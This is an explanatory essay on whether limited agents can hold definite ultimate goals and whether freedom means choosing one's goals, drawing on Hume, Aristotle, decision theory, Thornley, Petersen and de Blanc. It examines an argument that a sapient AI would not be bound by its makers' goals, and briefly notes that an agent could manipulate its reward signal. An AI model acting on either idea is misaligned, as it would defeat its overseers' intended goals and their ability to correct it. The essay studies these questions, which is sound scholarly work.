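# Whether agents can have ultimate goals under uncertainty, and whether freedom means choosing one's own goals

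## The two questions and the terms they need

An agent is anything that acts to bring things about, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. An ultimate goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Most philosophy about ultimate goals concerns which ones people ought to have, but there are two more basic questions. Can an agent with limited knowledge and computing power have a definite ultimate goal? And does freedom mean choosing one's own goals, or is a person free enough if she can act on whatever goals she happens to have? Some writers consider the two questions together and conclude that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not be bound by the goals people gave it.

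### Where the chain of reasons stops

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful. The man can give no reason for hating pain. Exercise and health are instrumental goals in this chain, and freedom from pain is the ultimate one. Hume adds that the man might instead say he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he could give no further reason for wanting pleasure.

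Two thousand years earlier, Aristotle had argued in *Nicomachean Ethics* that chains of goals must end somewhere. He starts with crafts that serve other crafts. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves military strategy, and strategy aims at victory. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity, and desire would be "empty and vain". The reasoning seems to be that an instrumental goal gets its whole point from what it serves. If every goal were instrumental, none would have a point, and nobody would have a reason to make a bridle. So if people's desires are not pointless, they desire something for its own sake.

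This shows that each chain has an end, but not that all chains share one. Aristotle goes on to speak of a single "chief good", but only on the condition that there is some end for which we desire everything else. A few chapters later he allows that there may be several final ends, and says that the most final of them would then be the one he is looking for. He also ranks ends by why people choose them. People choose wealth and flutes for the sake of other things. They choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness, so the same thing can be both an ultimate and an instrumental goal. Happiness is the only end they never choose for the sake of anything else.

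The regress argument also doesn't show that the end of the chain is precise, or that the agent could say what it is. Aristotle reports that nearly everyone agrees the highest good is happiness, but that they disagree about what happiness is. Often the same man identifies it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Aristotle therefore considers it a platitude to call happiness the chief good until somebody gives a clearer account of what happiness is.

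Hume agrees that the chain has to stop, and adds that reason cannot justify the end where it stops. For Hume, we use reason to discover what is true and false, including which actions lead to which results. The man can learn by reasoning that exercise will keep him healthy, but not that he should mind pain. A reason for wanting something is always, in Hume's view, some further thing that it leads to, and at the end of the chain nothing further is left. Ultimate ends appeal to people through feeling alone. Aristotle thinks we can still argue about what the ultimate end is. A flute-player's good lies in playing the flute well, so if human beings have a characteristic function, their good should lie in performing it well. He takes that function to be a life of rational activity and concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue.

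The disagreement bears on both questions. If Hume is right, someone who sets out to choose an ultimate goal has nothing to choose by except what she already cares about. His separation of reason from desire also lends support to the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any ultimate goal. As Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out, though, the thesis can stand without Hume. (Bostrom's own term is "final goal", and online forums often have "terminal goal". Both mean an ultimate goal.)

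### Limited agents, utility functions and world models

A limited agent, or bounded agent, has finite time, memory, computing power and knowledge. Every person and every machine that anyone could build is a limited agent. The idealised agent in much decision theory, by contrast, can work out the consequences of every option instantly.

Limits affect goals as well as plans. Bostrom mentions that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, since these take up memory. He also describes an agent that discards part of its own goal because that part is unlikely to be worth the resources needed to store it. Limits also affect what counts as a sensible way to pursue a goal. Dennis (2020), replying to a paper on AI autonomy by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, considers agents that are short of time or memory. Such an agent may pick an action that is good enough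 and quick to find instead of searching for the best one.

A utility function is the usual formal way to represent an ultimate goal. It is a rule *u* that gives every possible outcome a number, with *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*. A runner might give 10 to a long life in good health, 6 to a long life with bad knees, and 0 to an early death.

The definition has two strong requirements that are easy to miss. First, any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so an agent with a utility function must either prefer one outcome or be indifferent for every pair of outcomes, including outcomes it has never thought about. Second, the agent's preferences cannot form a cycle. If it preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, then *u*(*x*) would have to be larger than *u*(*y*), *u*(*y*) larger than *u*(*z*), and *u*(*z*) larger than *u*(*x*). That would make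 *u*(*x*) larger than itself, which is impossible, so no utility function fits those preferences.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) sets out the common reasoning that a rational agent must have a well-defined goal, then attacks it. According to this reasoning, a system without such a goal would have no basis for choosing what to do, so it would either do nothing or act arbitrarily, and in neither case would it be a rational agent. On this conception, an agent's ultimate goal is implicit in its utility function: it is the outcome to which the function assigns the highest number.

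The last term is the world model, the concepts and beliefs with which an agent represents the world and in which its goals are stated. Totschnig's example is a self-driving car whose world model covers only road traffic and whose goal is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. The Ethics Blog (2022), published at Uppsala University, explains Totschnig's point by saying that the car's goal has no meaning outside road traffic. Engineers can give the same car a different goal, and Totschnig's example is knocking over all the stop signs in a given area. That goal still depends on the world model, because "stop sign" is one of the model's concepts and an agent that lacked it could not have the goal.

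### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of failure

"Uncertainty" covers at least three different conditions, and arguments about ultimate goals go wrong easily when they slide from one to another.

The most familiar kind is uncertainty about facts. The runner does not know whether her knees will hold up. Her goal is the same either way, and she lacks only information about how to reach it. Hume uses two cases to isolate this condition. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, a mistake of fact that more information would have prevented. Nero already had all the relevant information when he killed Agrippina, because he knew she was his mother.

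An agent can also be uncertain about which goal is its own. The runner may not know whether she runs for her health or for the company. Bostrom suggests that people often let their ultimate goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are. He distinguishes this from cases where the goal itself changes. Somebody who decides to have a child may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, though she does not particularly value it now. Strictly speaking, uncertainty about one's own goal presupposes that one already has a goal, and whether limited agents have one is the question in dispute.

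The hardest condition to describe is uncertainty about possibilities the agent has never conceived. An agent unsure about the weather can list rain and sunshine and give each a probability, but it cannot do that for something it has no concept of. Totschnig asks what people today would make of a goal phrased in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning bodies gave off. Should they read the words as the people who wrote the goal understood them, or as those people would have understood them if they had known modern chemistry? The writers could not have settled this in advance, because modern chemistry was not among the possibilities they could consider. The biologist Jaeger (2023) thinks living beings are in something like this position all the time. They experience what he calls a large world, in which most problems are ill-defined.

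A goal can fail in three ways. It is undefined if it doesn't determine how to judge some outcomes. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and Totschnig, following the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether a clip-shaped object still counts as a paper clip once the AI has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. A goal is inconsistent if it leads to conflicting judgments, as when someone wants never to lie and never to hurt a friend's feelings, but a friend who sings badly asks for an opinion of his singing. A goal is unusable if the agent cannot work out how to act on it. For example, the rules of chess determine which opening moves are best against perfect play, but no player has ever been able to calculate them.

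The claim that an agent "has no well-defined ultimate goal" can mean any of the three. The chess player's goal is completely defined and perfectly consistent, but he still cannot compute which move best serves it. So even a very good argument that limited agents cannot calculate the best action leaves open whether there is one. Conversely, someone could find the paper-clip question easy to compute under either interpretation but have no idea which interpretation to choose, and a faster computer would not help.

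### Two freedoms

A person has the freedom to act on her goals when nothing stops her from doing what she wants. She has the freedom to choose her goals when her most basic wants are up to her. People can have either freedom without the other. A prisoner who resolves to devote his life to scholarship has chosen a goal, but the guards limit his pursuit of it by deciding which books he gets. A contented heir may do as he pleases every day without ever having asked whether what pleases him is worth having.

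Totschnig finds the same split in the word "autonomy". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can pick suitable actions without human guidance, and they assume that someone has already set its purpose. Philosophers usually mean the capacity to choose one's own purpose. Kant described this capacity as giving oneself the law, and Sartre, in a very different way, put it at the centre of human existence. An agent autonomous in the philosophers' sense might decide for itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

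Choosing instrumental goals is not enough for this stronger freedom. A self-driving car that plans a detour sets itself a new goal, reaching the side street, but only because the side street leads to the destination it was given. Totschnig makes the same criticism of a 2004 design by Witkowski and Stathis, who required an autonomous agent to set and maintain its own agenda of goals. Their agent is also given a fixed ordering of preferences, which determines the goals on its agenda.

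### The argument in four steps

The argument that joins the two questions also uses the term "sapient being", which means a being that can give and ask for reasons, rather than one that only senses and reacts.

1. Limited agents have no well-defined ultimate goal.
2. So they must select goals as they go, since no ultimate goal settles in advance what they should pursue.
3. When sapient beings select goals in this way, that selection is freedom.
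4. So a sapient AI would not be bound by the goals it had earlier, including those its makers gave it.

A reader can accept or reject each step separately, even though the argument links them with "so". Someone may agree that limited agents lack a well-defined ultimate goal but doubt that they select goals, because such agents might act from habit or obey the last instruction they received. Someone else may agree that agents select goals but refuse to call this freedom, because they think a person is free when she can act on her wants, wherever those came from.

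Jaeger holds that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm gets its target from an external agent. Someone who agrees with him could accept everything the argument claims about people and still deny that it applies to an AI that runs as an algorithm.

Totschnig comes close to the fourth step without taking the other three. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world, including itself, may well change its ultimate goal. His opponents rely on what he calls the finality argument, that a rational agent never changes its ultimate goal because the change would not serve that goal. His reply starts from the claim that as the AI learns more about the world, its understanding of what the goal means and whether it is valid also develops. He claims only that such an AI is possible in general, and says he does not mean that anyone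 could build one today.

Finally, "not bound by" is weaker than "will abandon". A person who is free to leave her profession may think it over carefully and stay. Even if all four steps are true, they do not rule out an AI that thinks carefully about the goal it was given and keeps it.

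## The case that a fixed ultimate goal survives uncertainty

Decision theorists argue that an agent can keep an ultimate goal under uncertainty because its goal is distinct from its beliefs. A goal ranks outcomes, while beliefs concern how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. New information changes the agent's beliefs and may therefore change its actions, but the ranking can stay the same.

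Suppose a doctor's ultimate goal is to save lives. Treatment A will certainly save 10 patients. Treatment B will save 30 if it works and nobody if it fails, and she thinks it has a 50% chance of working. On average B saves 0.5 × 30 = 15 lives, so she chooses B. If she came to believe that B had only a 20% chance of working, its average would fall to 6 and she would choose A. Her choice changes when the probability falls below one-third, but her goal stays the same.

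If she had a perfect test that showed beforehand whether B would work, she would use B the half of the time that it works, saving 30, and otherwise use A, saving 10. Her average would rise by five lives, to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20. She can calculate the test's value only because she measures both results by the same goal. An agent with no ranking of outcomes would have no reason to run the test.

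The example assumes that she can list the possible outcomes and do the sums, and critics of ultimate goals attack both assumptions.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

It isn't obvious that someone who wants to save lives should go by averages. A theorem from the 1940s, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, explains when she can. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Treatment B is a lottery, and treatment A is a lottery with only one outcome. They proved that an agent's preferences fit the rule "maximise expected utility" if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists them:

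- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so bad that the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else.

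We can build the utility function from the doctor's own preferences. We assign 0 to saving nobody and 1 to saving 30 patients, then ask her what chance of saving 30 she would find exactly as good as saving 10 for certain. Her answer is the utility of saving 10. If she answers one in three, that fits a utility proportional to the number of lives saved, and she will choose by averages as above. A more cautious doctor might answer 0.6. Treatment B is worth only 0.5 to her, so she chooses A. Both doctors want to save more people rather than fewer, and both can satisfy all four axioms. "Save lives" is therefore not yet a full ultimate goal in the theorem's sense, because it leaves open how much risk to take.

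The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, gives another function that fits the preferences equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. This arbitrariness causes a lot of trouble once there are two goals.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to represent preferences that satisfy the axioms, but not that anybody's preferences do satisfy them, or that an agent must store and consult a table of utilities. The theorem is also about preferences at a single time. An agent that wants one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday can satisfy all the axioms on both days, so satisfying them doesn't guarantee that an AI would keep its goal.

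The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, but a later one by Leonard Savage derives them from the agent's preferences. The doctor doesn't need to know the true success rate of treatment B, as long as her choices are consistent with some definite estimate of it.

### Uncertainty about the goal itself

Unlike the doctor, an agent might be unsure what her real goal is. Suppose her credence (degree of belief) is 0.6 that it is goal 1 and 0.4 that it is goal 2. Option *a* scores 10 by goal 1 and 0 by goal 2, while option *b* scores 0 by goal 1 and 20 by goal 2. If she weights the scores by her credences, *a* gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 and *b* gets 0.4 × 20 = 8. She picks *b*, even though she thinks goal 1 is more likely to be hers, because the options differ by 20 points on goal 2 and only 10 on goal 1.

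*Intuitive supergoal uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this agent may still have an ultimate goal (a "supergoal"). On its account, uncertainty about goals requires both a set of weights over possible goals and a process that can shift those weights. Without that process, the agent has one goal, which assigns to each outcome the weighted sum of the utilities. Someone whose weights are permanently 60:40 between two goals is then no more uncertain about what she wants than someone who likes both wine and cheese.

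An agent whose weights can shift also fits the decision theorist's picture. Suppose she could find out for certain which goal is hers before choosing. There is a 0.6 probability that she would then choose *a* and score 10, and a 0.4 probability that she would choose *b* and score 20, for an average of 14 instead of 8. Finding out is worth 6 to her, just as the test was worth five lives to the doctor. Her overall aim, to do well by whichever goal is really hers, stays the same.

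The doctor's test reveals a fact about a drug, but it is hard to say what test would reveal a person's goal. The LessWrong post considers more than a dozen possible sources of the feeling of uncertainty about goals, and only in some of them is there anything to find out. People sometimes learn what they want by trying things, as the post's author did with unfamiliar foods and computer science. They may also have one fixed goal and get conflicting evidence about it when they look back at what they have done. But perhaps a person's choices are just incoherent, and weights over goals are a clumsy way of describing them. In that case, no investigation could reveal the person's real goal, and the comparison with the doctor fails.

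### The problem of a common scale

If we halve all of goal 2's scores, option *b* scores 10 on that goal instead of 20, so its weighted total is 4, and *a* wins by 6 to 4. At three quarters of the original scale, *a* and *b* would tie at 6. Rescaling doesn't change how goal 2 ranks outcomes or lotteries, so under the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem all three versions represent the same goal. But the agent's choice depends on which version she uses.

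She can't settle this with her credences alone, because they measure only how likely each goal is to be hers. She also needs an exchange rate between a unit of one goal and a unit of the other. Without it, she is like a shopper who knows that one coat costs 10 and another costs 20, but not in which currencies.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord address the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Their opening example is Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria. She knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. By default, they recommend weighting the strength of the reasons for each option under a theory by one's credence in that theory. This requires a way to compare the strength of reasons across theories, and there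 may not be one even for very similar theories.

Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. If saving a life is used as the common unit for comparing them, the exchange rate depends on whose life it is, even though both theories imply that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving the second is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If both are 64, saving the second is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale and still 9 on the utilitarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

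MacAskill and colleagues think some philosophers go too far in concluding that comparisons between theories are always or almost always impossible. For example, two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count agree completely about cases that involve only humans, so the value of saving a human life gives them an obvious common unit. People also easily understand the statement that someone used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, though it compares the strength of two moral views. These examples count against the blanket claim, but they work because the two views in each pair have so much in common. An agent torn between, say, knowledge and justice can't assume that those goals do.

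Even a natural unit can give strange results. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness and values one unit of each equally. She could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If everyone starts with one unit, total happiness rises by 6 billion units and the average falls by half a unit. When each view is weighted by her confidence in it, the sum is higher for the larger population unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters.

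### Choosing without an exchange rate

When theories have no common unit, one could treat them like voters and apply the Borda rule, which uses only how each theory ranks the options. An option's score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, weighted by credence. If the only options are *a* and *b*, *a* gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and *b* gets −0.2, however much is at stake under goal 2. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the rule only for theories that provide nothing beyond a ranking.

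Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. Goal 2's scores run from 0 to 20 and goal 1's from 0 to 10, so this method halves goal 2's scores, and *a* wins by 6 to 4. MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance voting, which rescales the theories until their scores have the same variance, a measure of spread around the average. They argue that only variance voting gives each theory an "equal say". With two options, it also halves goal 2's scores.

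The two methods can disagree when there are more options. Add six, of which three score 10 by both goals and three score 0 by goal 1 and 10 by goal 2. Goal 1 now gives four options 10 and four options 0. Goal 2 gives one option 20, one option 0 and the other six 10. Both sets of scores have a variance of 25, so variance voting leaves the scales alone and ranks *b* above *a*, by 8 to 6. Lockhart's method still halves goal 2 and ranks *a* above *b*. (Neither is the best choice any more, since the options that score 10 by both goals beat them on either method.)

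Variance voting has therefore reversed its ranking of *a* and *b* merely because other options were added. Equalising the variance over all possible options, rather than only those on offer, would prevent this, and MacAskill and colleagues discuss both versions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson raises a broader objection. He argues that methods that avoid comparing theories' units, including the Borda rule and variance voting, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

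So the decision theorist can handle uncertainty between goals, but only if the agent has an exchange rate between them, which gives her a definite overall goal. If she has no exchange rate, the choice between *a* and *b* may be undefined, and more information about their consequences won't help her.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms is that it will lose money otherwise. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. Starting with Z, she pays $1 to trade Z for Y, another to trade Y for X, and a third to trade X for Z. Now she has Z again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

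In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a similar story about someone who wastes her time on taxi rides because her preferences between cities are circular. He points out that the argument doesn't determine which city she should prefer. There are six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings, and any of them would prevent this kind of waste. This fits Hume's view of ultimate ends quite well, since consistency limits the form of a person's preferences but not their content.

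Yudkowsky and others also make the much larger claim that any agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, states the claim but adds that those situations may never arise. People who accept the claim often infer that advanced AI systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility, since they presumably won't follow dominated strategies. If this inference is right, capable agents will tend to have well-defined ultimate goals whatever they are uncertain about.

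### Thornley's reply

Thornley checked the theorems that people cite for this claim and found that none proves it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's refers to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments, money pumps, aren't theorems because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

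Thornley argues against completeness. Completeness can fail even though an agent faced with two options has to do something, because there are two ways of having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, so no single utility function represents its preferences.

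A trader might be able to exploit the gap. In a money pump that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the woman would start with, say, the egg and a dollar. She trades them for the album, which she doesn't consider worse, and then trades the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't consider worse than the album, so she has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

Her preferences don't force her to make the second trade, though. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the egg and the dollar together, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He argues that this policy protects her against every money pump for completeness.

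The policy also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can work out in advance what she would do at each stage. Suppose the policy forced her to take option C when she preferred option B. It could only have ruled out B because B was worse than something she had turned down earlier. By transitivity, C would also be worse than that earlier option. But then she would have foreseen that everything at this stage was worse than what she could have had, and she would never have reached this stage.

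In a 2022 book, Gustafsson builds a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, not on past options. Thornley answers that a prediction about AI systems needs a different premise, that they will in fact ignore past options. An AI that follows his policy doesn't ignore them. His point also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

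### Yudkowsky's response and the later debate

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's essay that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and that he didn't expect the agent to object, since it has no preference between them. He thought this argument for completeness, together with the complete class theorem, produced exactly the kind of theorem that Thornley had said didn't exist. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would refuse the swap that completes the pump.

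Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of something powerful that steers the future, isn't a utility maximiser, and still doesn't follow dominated strategies. He said that a rock doesn't follow dominated strategies either, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He gave an abstract example of his own, an agent as powerful as you like with a preferential gap between two of its options.

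Another commenter gave the example of an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. The agent has no preference between three apples with one banana and one apple with three bananas. If it also follows Thornley's policy, it escapes the money pumps used to argue for completeness. This example casts doubt on the general claim, but it doesn't show that anyone who tries to build a very capable agent will end up with one like this. Thornley conceded that the most powerful agents people could build might well be close to utility maximisers, but he disputed the idea that a powerful agent with incomplete preferences would later turn into a maximiser to avoid losses.

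Thornley also conceded two details. Suppose an agent turns down $10 in favor of a coin flip that pays $30 or nothing, loses, and is then offered $9. Under the original policy, it would refuse, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. He therefore restricted the policy to cases where the agent hasn't resolved any uncertainty since turning down the earlier option.

Thornley's second and more important concession was to become less sure that advanced AI systems would know in advance which trades they would face. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but have a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity. If it doesn't foresee the later trades, it can be money-pumped. It might pick C over A, then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley accepted that there might therefore be reason to expect advanced AI systems to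 have transitive preferences after all.

An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences still has something like a fixed goal. One commenter suggested describing such an agent with a set of utility functions, so that it prefers one option to another only when every function ranks the first higher. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem. The agent torn between goal 1 and goal 2, with no exchange rate between them, fits this description if the rule allows ties. She prefers an option that scores 10 by both goals to option *a*, which scores 10 and 0, because it is better by one goal and no worse by the other. She prefers neither *a* nor *b* to the other, so either choice is consistent with her goals.

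Charlie Steiner, also in the comments, doubted that such gaps would last, because an agent that stays consistent with its past choices will look from the outside as if it has complete preferences once it has made enough choices. Thornley agreed that once the agent has chosen A over B, it must act as if it prefers A to anything worse than B, and that a wide enough variety of choices would eventually close all the gaps, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen. Even if Steiner is right, two agents that start with the same incomplete preferences could end up pursuing different goals because they met the same options in a different order. Each would then have a well-defined goal, but its choices would have partly produced that goal, so the goal could not have guided those choices.

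## The case that ultimate goals are undefined for limited agents

Critics of ultimate goals think limited agents often can't do what the doctor did, but their arguments support different conclusions. Some argue that an agent's concepts are too vague, or too likely to change, for it to rank every outcome. Others argue that it can't list the outcomes, or can't finish the calculations in the time it has.

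### What counts as a paper clip

An agent states its goal in the terms of its world model, so the goal is only as precise as those terms. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what counts as a paper clip for Bostrom's paper-clip maker. Do staples or C-clamps count? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long and couldn't hold any real paper, or if it is so flimsy that it would snap at the first attempt? Does an exact copy of a paper clip in a simulated world count?

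An office manager never needs to answer these questions, but a machine whose goal is to make as many clips as possible does, because microscopic or simulated clips may take far fewer resources to make than steel ones. It has a strong incentive to seek out the cases its goal leaves unclear. Showing it a sample clip and asking for more things like that doesn't help much, since somebody still has to specify what "like that" means. Petersen points out that the sample also has a history and dust on its surface, and a new clip might or might not need to share them. He thinks programmers could answer some of the questions in advance, but many would remain.

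Petersen considers a goal that might avoid everyday words by mentioning only an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, each within some tolerance, and leaving out what the objects are for. Totschnig thinks this goal would be open to interpretation too. The sizes might be given in metres, for example. A metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so its definition depends on the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second". These depend on further terms, and all of them depend on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at a certain time. Tegmark considers this impractical, and Totschnig considers it impossible because there is no unambiguous way to identify particles, positions and times.

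For example, suppose someone in 1850 had asked for clips 30 millimetres long, to within a tenth of a millimetre. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, an object's length depends on how fast it moves relative to whoever measures it. A clip on a very fast spaceship could be the right length for the crew and too short for people on Earth. The sensible solution is to measure each clip while at rest beside it, but the person who asked for the clips had not chosen this, because he didn't know there was a choice to make.

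An essay on the forum LessWrong extends the argument from meaning using semiotics, the theory of signs. Its author considers a program that has learned to find a yellow cheese in a maze. If the program is simple, its goal is little more than a colour and a shape. A superintelligent program would understand that the maze is part of a computer game, and might plan to get the cheese back by building another virtual maze. The author infers that the cheese would mean something different to it. On this view, signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs, so any new knowledge that an agent can use in its plans changes the meaning of its goal.

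One commenter replied that this is true only from the program's point of view. People outside can keep their own description fixed and say that both programs want the yellow cheese, though the cleverer one has a richer conception of it. The author answered that the human description also depends on the associations people have at a given moment. But the commenter seems to be right, because if every useful fact changed a goal, a girl who wants to visit her grandmother would have a different goal as soon as she learned which train to take.

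The history of the metre also suggests that Totschnig's point has limited practical effect. Scientists have defined the metre by a metal bar, then by a wavelength of light, and now by the speed of light, and the measured lengths of everyday objects did not noticeably change. When a theory changes, most judgments made under the old one survive. The agent can also act on a goal without settling every question of interpretation. It can prefer one option to another whenever the first is better under every reasonable interpretation, so it will prefer a thousand ordinary steel clips to nine hundred. Thornley defends this kind of incomplete but orderly preference.

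The argument from meaning shows that goals are undefined for some outcomes. How much this matters depends on the agent. An office supplier could go a whole career without meeting an unclear case, but Petersen's machine would meet them as soon as it became powerful enough to make very small clips. The argument doesn't show that goals are inconsistent, as a goal would be if, in Petersen's example, it both demanded and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres.

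### When the concepts change

Vague terms can cause trouble even if the agent never learns anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents that do learn, by replacing their world model with a better one. In his main example, an agent that believes in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description of the world at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means in the new model.

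Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those effects. The agent may also find a way to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state in the new model, the agent works out the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one, then averages the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If a new state corresponds to old state A with probability 0.7 and old state B with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's.

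These probabilities should depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. De Blanc therefore looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets the agent use either model to approximate the other's predictions. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a program search for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

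He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square with each of the two old interior squares at a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

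The result would be stranger if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square a utility of 0.503. The agent would then consider standing on the middle square about as good as an even chance of standing on the second square or ending up at one end. Nobody gave the agent this preference; it follows from the middle square's position in the corridor.

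A smaller example shows how a choice can depend on such a number. Suppose a laundry robot's old model includes only wet shirts, with utility 0, and dry shirts, with utility 1. Its new model adds damp shirts. Method X will certainly leave a shirt damp. Method Y will leave it dry with probability 0.6 and wet otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.6. The robot should use X if a damp shirt's utility is more than 0.6, and Y if it is less. The old goal doesn't assign a utility to damp shirts, and both 0.3 and 0.8 are consistent with that goal and with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

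The robot might try to recover the missing value from its sensor. If the sensor reads "dry" for 70% of damp shirts, a translation based only on matching sensor readings would treat damp as 70% dry and 30% wet. A damp shirt would then be worth 0.7, and the robot would choose X. With a sensor that reads "dry" for only 30% of damp shirts, it would choose Y. Presumably its owners didn't want their preferences about laundry to depend on which sensor the robot has.

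De Blanc's best answer is that programmers could give the agent a family of possible world models, define the goal in one of them, and have it translated automatically into the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility function covering every model in the family. This works for models that programmers can foresee. But de Blanc calls his own method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and would take too much computation for large ones. Someone also has to choose the translation rule, and two reasonable rules could give the robot opposite preferences between X and Y.

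Here too the goal is undefined, but only in part. If damp is no better than dry and no worse than wet, the robot can still prefer a method that certainly leaves shirts dry to one that certainly leaves them wet, without knowing the value of damp. Its owners could also tell it how much they value damp shirts. The difficulty is greatest when the owners are no longer available, or would have to learn the new concepts themselves before they could answer. Totschnig compares this to the long debate over how to interpret a political constitution whose drafters could not have known what later readers know.

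### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The robot at least has the concept of a damp shirt when it chooses, but an agent often has to choose before anyone has thought of the outcome that will matter most.

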